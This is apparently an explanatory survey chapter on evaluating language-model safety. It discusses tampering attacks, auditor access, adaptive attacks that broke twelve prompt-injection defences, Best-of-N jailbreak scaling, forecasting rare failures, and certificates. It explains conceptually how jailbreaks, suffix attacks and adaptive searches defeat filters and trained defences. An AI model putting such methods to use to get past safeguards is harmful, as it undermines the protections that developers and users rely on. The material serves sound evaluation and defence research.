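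The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a secret attack from AISI, known only to the team members affiliated with that institute, on 60 models. The amount that fine-tuning recovers is therefore a cautious estimate of what input attacks could recover, but the five exceptions show that it is not a guaranteed upper limit.

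A cautious estimate can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Tampering raised the rerouted model's score by 40 points, while the best input attack raised it by two. If the model were closed, the tampering result would not be good evidence that some undiscovered prompt could recover the other 38 points. Tampering scores also don't correctly rank the models' resistance to input attacks. Representation rerouting looks worse than RMU after tampering (66% versus 57%) but better under input attacks (28% versus 34%).

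Milder kinds of tampering are better for telling models apart. Attacks on embeddings and activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks. A statistical model predicted the result of the worst input attack slightly better when it used tampering results as well as input-attack results. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

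The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish whether the two kinds of attack succeed on the same models. Every model in both experiments descends from Llama 3 8B, so the 64 out of 65 result is closer to a single finding about Llama 3 8B than to 65 independent findings.

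### What auditors should be allowed to see

People outside the company that built a model usually have to test it as a black box. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. They knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Governments were already calling for audits, but often without specifying what auditors should be able to see.

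They first argue that an auditor can try only a tiny part of the input space and has to guess which part matters, so the results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A black-box auditor also can't test the parts of a product separately. If the heron chatbot never says the word, the model may be following its instruction, or a filter may be deleting the word from its replies. If it's a filter, a spelling it doesn't recognise would get through.

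With the weights, an auditor can use stronger attacks, look for abilities that reappear after fine-tuning, and examine how the model represents its input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. With text alone, the auditor can only look for signs of this in conversations, but the activations make it possible to test whether the model represents the user's politics. If classifiers find no trace of the user's politics there, that is better evidence than many conversations that show no flattery, though it isn't proof, since a better classifier might find one.

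The claim about stronger attacks is the weakest part of this argument. Gradient attacks are clearly stronger in computer vision, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive for language models, and the comparisons in HarmBench and *SoK* support this. Casper and colleagues also point out that the two kinds of search find different failures, because a person or an attacking model would rarely produce a gibberish suffix. The unlearning results, which came a year later, are probably the best support for their position, since black-box tests missed most of the knowledge that remained after unlearning.

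They also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This would save a lot of work, because finding suitable settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months and the developer has usually done it already.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) demands less, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asking when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Their results also reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is the best argument against relying on tampering alone. A closed chatbot may come with filters, usage limits and staff who review suspicious accounts, and an auditor who studies only the weights learns nothing about them. An audit of a closed product therefore needs both tampering tests for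 the model and black-box tests for the service around it.

The more common objection is that the weights could leak. A thief could run the model without any safeguards, and competitors could learn trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do nearly all of this work without taking a copy away. They also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another, while laws and contracts can bar auditors from conflicts of interest, as they do in finance.

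### Access without a copy

Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements that lie between a chat window and a copy of the weights:

- **A research interface.** The auditor sends a program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. The program may compute gradients, change activations or fine-tune the model, but it can't export the weights.
- **A mock model.** The auditor develops the tests on a stand-in, with full access to it, and then submits them to run once on the real model.
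- **A secure room.** The auditor works at the developer's offices with unrestricted access. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on a similar principle, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Casper and colleagues call the first arrangement "de facto white-box access" because it allows every attack that would be possible with the weights. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor deduce the weights, while a small sample of the weights themselves would probably reveal little of value. The researchers therefore suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. A secure room is more flexible, but the auditors have to travel to it, which a small organisation may not be able to afford.

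Limiting access to named auditors also avoids a problem Google faced with its fine-tuning reports, where it could not withhold detail from attackers without withholding it from honest customers. A company could give full reports only to a few auditors under contract. Developers already do something like this for their own testers. For example, OpenAI gave the attacker it used to test Atlas the browser agent's full reasoning.

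### Models that anyone can download

Every attacker has white-box access to an open-weight model from the day of release. Tampering is therefore an ordinary attack, and the relevant figure for the rerouted model is 66% rather than 28%. Filters on the developer's servers don't affect anyone who runs the model on their own computer. If a serious weakness turns up later, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.

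Developers haven't always tested for tampering. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its red teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention it, although Meta was about to release the weights of both. An input attack on a model with released weights measures how it responds to ordinary users but gives little evidence of what a determined person could get from it.

*TamperBench* (2026) offers developers a standard set of tampering attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful examples and on harmless ones. It measures how harmful the model's answers become and how well the model still performs on general questions. The second measurement matters because clumsy tampering can remove a model's restrictions but leave it unable to give useful answers.

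Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past few years, and the need for one that works is growing. *TamperBench* puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, whose makers have begun to warn that their models may be reaching dangerous levels of ability.

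## What does it show when a search finds nothing?

When a search finds no input that makes a model fail, the model may have no failures among the inputs the attacker is allowed to use, or the search may have been too weak, too short or aimed at the wrong score. A single input that makes the model fail, however, is enough to prove that it can fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

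A clean result is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a failure had there been one. Suppose the operator of the heron chatbot thinks it equally likely that some short suffix makes it say the word and that none does. If $w$ is the chance that the search finds such a suffix when one exists, then after an unsuccessful search the probability that one exists is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-w)}{0.5\,(1-w) + 0.5} = \frac{1-w}{2-w}.$$

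ARCA solved about 11% of the puzzles to which Carlini and colleagues knew the answers. If a search has an 11% chance of finding an attack that exists ($w = 0.11$), its failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 47%, so the operator learns almost nothing. With $w = 0.95$, the probability would fall to about 5%. Nobody knows $w$ for a new model, and a defence can lower $w$ without making the model any safer.

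### When the gradient misleads

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before an image reaches a classifier. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is exactly zero. An attacker who relies on the gradient therefore can't tell how to change the pixel. But raising the pixel to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, which may well help to change the label, and a search that tries random changes of that size can find this with queries alone.

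Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient and describe two other ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Some defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one alteration may be wrong for the next. Others pass the input through the same processing many times. If each pass halves the gradient, 50 passes shrink it by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

An attacker who knows about the problem can usually work around it. For the rounding defence, write $g$ for the rounding and $f$ for the classifier. The attacker runs $f(g(x))$ as normal on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

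$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This works because rounding hardly changes the image. When a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations. When a defence processes the image repeatedly, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients neither vanish nor explode.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine image defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers had reported robustness to attackers who had the weights, and seven of the defences relied on spoiled gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partially, reducing its accuracy to 55%. The attackers changed the images no more than the original papers had allowed, so the defences had not been robust even within the limits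 those papers set.

The paper lists five signs that a gradient is misleading:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

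Each of these signs should be impossible if the white-box search is working properly. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so if white-box attacks succeed less often than black-box ones, the search must be at fault. Other researchers began to use the list as a test, and judged a defence sound if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences spoil the gradient without showing the signs.

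The signs are also harder to interpret for language models, where gradient searches are unreliable even without a defence. For instance, TAP succeeded far more often than GCG against R2D2, but R2D2 was trained on strings that GCG produced, which is enough to explain the gap even if the gradient has no fault.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for images. The table groups the defences by how they are meant to work. The rates for the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind them.

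| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Defences | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording or markers keep the model on the user's task or warn it against harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
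| Secret knowledge | A hidden check, unknown to the attacker, reveals whether the text has diverted the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% on MELON, every case on Data Sentinel |

The attacks followed the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. Eight of the defences were attacked by humans and by an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. The other four were attacked with reinforcement learning, and one of those, RPO, was also attacked with a gradient method. The 95% rate for MELON assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Without that knowledge, the rate was 76%.

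Much of the difference from the original papers comes from their test methods. Many replayed a fixed set of known attacks or ran a standard search such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the defence in question. The next table compares a fixed test with an adaptive search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses email, calendars and similar tools and may encounter planted instructions. The fixed test used one standard injection template, and the search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases.

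| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

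On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini and then ran the template would have measured a 0% success rate and learned nothing about the defence, so it is worth running every test on the undefended model too. That comparison can still overrate a defence. On Gemini, adding PIGuard or MELON cut the template's success rate from 30% to 0%, but the search still succeeded in most cases. The median successful search on Gemini with MELON took 20 queries.

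The main result, a success rate of more than 90% against most defences, also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini the search exceeded 80% only once, and Spotlighting seems to have lowered its success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because their results varied a good deal between runs.

A defence that resists attacks can also make an agent much less useful. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the filters, but the agent on Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

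The measured robustness of a defence can depend heavily on the search used to attack it. Against circuit breakers, Geisler and colleagues found success rates from 2% to 50% with different searches, and Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with a trained attacker. The experiments differ in their details, but anyone who stopped after the 2% result would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

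### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to plant instructions in what an AgentDojo agent would read. The 40 challenges covered various models and five of the defences. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

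According to the paper, people beat every challenge, although a few of its success rates appear as 0.0%. Those zeros may be due to rounding, or to the contest counting an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task. The rates are a poor measure of the defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of attempts succeeded against Spotlighting and only 28.8% against the undefended model. Participants chose where to spend their effort, and some were much more skilled than others, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker.

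People and the evolutionary search attacked the same 29 combinations of case, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them and people collectively on 100%. This comparison is quite favourable to people, because a combination counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred participants broke it, while the search had a single run at each. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten people by a wide margin in a similar arena.

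The contest shows that the search missed about nine combinations that had a working attack. A company that ran the same search on only those combinations would have found no attacks and reported a perfect score.

### What the study leaves open

The twelve defences were not a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. They also followed each original paper's own benchmark where they could, so the results should not be used to rank the defences. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs from ten to several hundred may still be useful to a company that notices and blocks suspicious accounts. The researchers say that filters are worth having as part of a larger system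 because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

Their standard for future papers is that the inventors of a defence should try as hard as they can to break it and fail. They suggest that inventors attack it by hand, since they know its weak points best, and release it in a form that others can easily test. *Claudini* proposes that defences should also, at a minimum, be tested against attacks developed by AI agents. A defence that passes all these tests could still fail against an attack nobody has thought of.

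### What a clean random test can rule out

Random testing gives up the hunt for the worst input, and in return it allows an exact statement about ordinary use. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

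With 3,000 clean trials, the operator of the heron chatbot can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the operator would need about three million clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and either assumption can easily fail. Suppose the operator runs 3,000 trials by asking 30 questions 100 times each, and one in 20 possible questions can draw out the word. The 3,000 replies then cover only 30 independent questions, and the chance that none of them can draw out the word is $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks that make many attempts, arguing that the number of attempts means little unless they really differ. It recommends counting the distinct replies as a check.

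Asking each question only once has the opposite weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plain harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74.0% at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

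With so many replies, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the 74.0% could still be false alarms.

Ten thousand replies per request is also a lot of computation, and here the weights help. Angell, Singhal and colleagues change the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the change. If $p(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the real model, $q(y)$ its probability under the altered one, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

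$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the heron chatbot says "heron" once in 10,000 replies and an altered version says it once in ten. In 500 replies from the altered version, about 50 contain the word. If each of those 50 was a thousand times as likely under the altered version, each counts as a thousandth of a reply, and the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$. Five hundred replies from the original chatbot would probably not have contained the word. In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

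The same study found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a bound for one set of questions may not hold for slightly different ones. No bound of this kind applies to an adversary, who doesn't draw questions at random, as Kim and colleagues' experiment with the word "purple" showed.

### What more attempts would find

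Testers would like to know what an attacker with a thousand times their budget could achieve. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict this fairly well for one very simple attack. Best-of-N makes random surface changes to a request, sends each version to the target, and stops when one works or after $N$ attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending each of 159 plain requests once succeeded on 0.6% of them, while Best-of-N succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

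The success rate, ASR, followed a power law over most of the range:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}.$$

A line through the two figures for Claude gives $b \approx 0.28$, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides the left-hand side by about 1.9. Extending the line to 100,000 attempts predicts a success rate of 88%.

Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result for 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and they were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well. People also checked every apparent success by hand. The program had stopped at the first reply the judge accepted, so if a person overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though later attempts might have worked. On some models this made the success rate seem to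 level off.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where a power law can come from. If every request had a 1% chance of success per attempt, only 37% of requests would survive 100 attempts, and almost none would survive 1,000. In reality some requests are much harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, and progress slows because the remaining requests are the hard ones. If the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of surviving requests falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. A tester who has measured the rate after $n$ attempts can then predict it for a larger $N$:

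$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - \text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tried this on twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. Their predictions of the result of 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.7 points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12.0. It treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, which reads too much into a search that found nothing. The fitted numbers apply only to the attack, target, judge and requests that produced them. One attack was behind another after one attempt but ahead by the fifteenth.

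The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts as $N$ grows because very hard requests are rarer than the beta distribution implies. The share of surviving requests would then fall increasingly faster than under a fixed power law, so a forecast far beyond the data would overstate the model's safety. This fits the underestimates of Hughes and colleagues. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and mostly from noise added to their embeddings, so the exact form of the curve for large closed models is still uncertain.

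All these forecasts predict the results of repeating one method. Best-of-N doesn't learn from failed attempts, and its curve can't predict when somebody will invent a better attack. On a model with circuit breakers, Best-of-N reached a 52% success rate after 10,000 attempts, far below the 100% that Nasr and colleagues achieved with an attacker that learned from its attempts.

### Forecasting rare failures in ordinary use

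A model may also pass every test and then fail once millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. They start from the elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that question $i$ draws out the unwanted behaviour. If users ask $n$ questions once each, the chance of at least one failure is

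$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single question looks dangerous.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst questions, which a small test is unlikely to include. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of things like record floods, suggest that for large $n$

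$$-\log p_n \approx c\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues find $c$ and $k$ by fitting a straight line, after taking logarithms again, to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose one question in 100 makes the heron chatbot say the word with a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in $n$ divides the figure by 1.5. For one question in 100,000 it would be 4.1, or a probability of about 1.7%. The operator would have good reason to expect the chatbot to say the word after release, even though it probably never did so in the test.

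The researchers tested the method on questions that a language model generated about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst ones. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

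Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which can be calculated from token probabilities in a single pass. Measuring whether the model gives useful instructions, however it words them, takes hundreds of replies per question. In 75% of cases, a smaller experiment of that kind correctly predicted whether any question would get useful instructions more than half the time.

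Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to plan a search. A red team with a fixed budget had to choose between a cheap attacker model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large. Always choosing the option that was more often right would have been correct 54% of the time.

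The method assumes that questions after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. If a new product brings in a different kind of user, or an attacker adapts to the model, the forecast no longer applies. The forecast also relies on only ten values, so an unlucky test set can distort it. The experiments never went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting and searching can miss different failures. A search may find a failure so rare that no user would ever meet it, or miss one that a forecast from ordinary questions would have predicted.

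### A proof that failures exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions there is always something for a search to find. They treat a model's text as a mixture of two sources, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but if the badly behaved source is much more likely than the other to have written the prompt, the model's continuation will still come mostly from the badly behaved source.

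Suppose the heron chatbot contains two sources, one that talks freely about herons and one that avoids them. The odds for the free source start at one to a billion. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies those odds by how many times likelier the free source was to write it than the other source. If that factor is about 150 for each sentence, five sentences raise the odds for the free source to more than 70 to one.

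The theorem gives the length of a prompt, in sentences, that is long enough to bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad source's:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

$\beta$ measures how well each sentence distinguishes the two sources. With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, a prompt of five sentences is enough. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only one or two sentences. Choosing the best behaved of several replies also makes the necessary prompt only slightly longer.

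The proof depends heavily on assuming that the bad source has some weight to begin with, behaves badly whatever the prompt, and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. A real model doesn't come divided into two such sources, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an unwanted trait and used it as a substitute for the bad source. Prompts sampled from this copy changed the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. The paper also shows results for a second trait, but both sets of experiments used Llama 2 models, so support for the mechanism is still limited.

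If the assumptions hold, an unsuccessful search over long enough prompts has missed one that works. The theorem doesn't show how an attacker without such a substitute could find that prompt. It also covers only the model, so a separate filter might still block the prompt or the reply.

### Proofs that some attacks must fail

A certificate is a proof that no change of a specified kind can defeat a defence. For an image classifier, it might show that changing every pixel by up to 1% can't alter the label. The proof calculates a limit on how much such changes can reduce the right label's lead in score over the other labels. If the lead is larger than that limit, no attack of this kind exists, so there is no need to search for one. The certificate doesn't cover rotating the image or changing the pixels by 2%.

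Certificates are possible for text too. Suppose a filter reliably blocks the plain request for the heron's name, and the operator worries about adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The operator can run the filter on the whole message and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens, then block the message if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added such a suffix, one of these 21 versions is the plain request, so the filter catches it. The 21 checks rule out all $1.3 \times 10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, which are too many for any search to try.

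The guarantee is strong but narrow. It doesn't cover a suffix of 21 tokens, tokens added in the middle, or any rewording that the filter doesn't recognise, so the defence would stop a standard GCG attack but not PAIR. It also doesn't help with the question about the area of a triangle, which the filter never blocked. The extra checks also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary messages, and the errors were independent, the defence would block 19% of them.

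Some defences against prompt injection make the agent decide which actions to take before it reads any outside text. This design guarantees that nothing in a web page or an email can add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their study because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. The design suits only some tasks, however. An assistant can plan in advance to fetch a calendar entry and summarise it. But if a user asks it to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests, it can't make the plan until it has read the email, and then the guarantee no longer applies.
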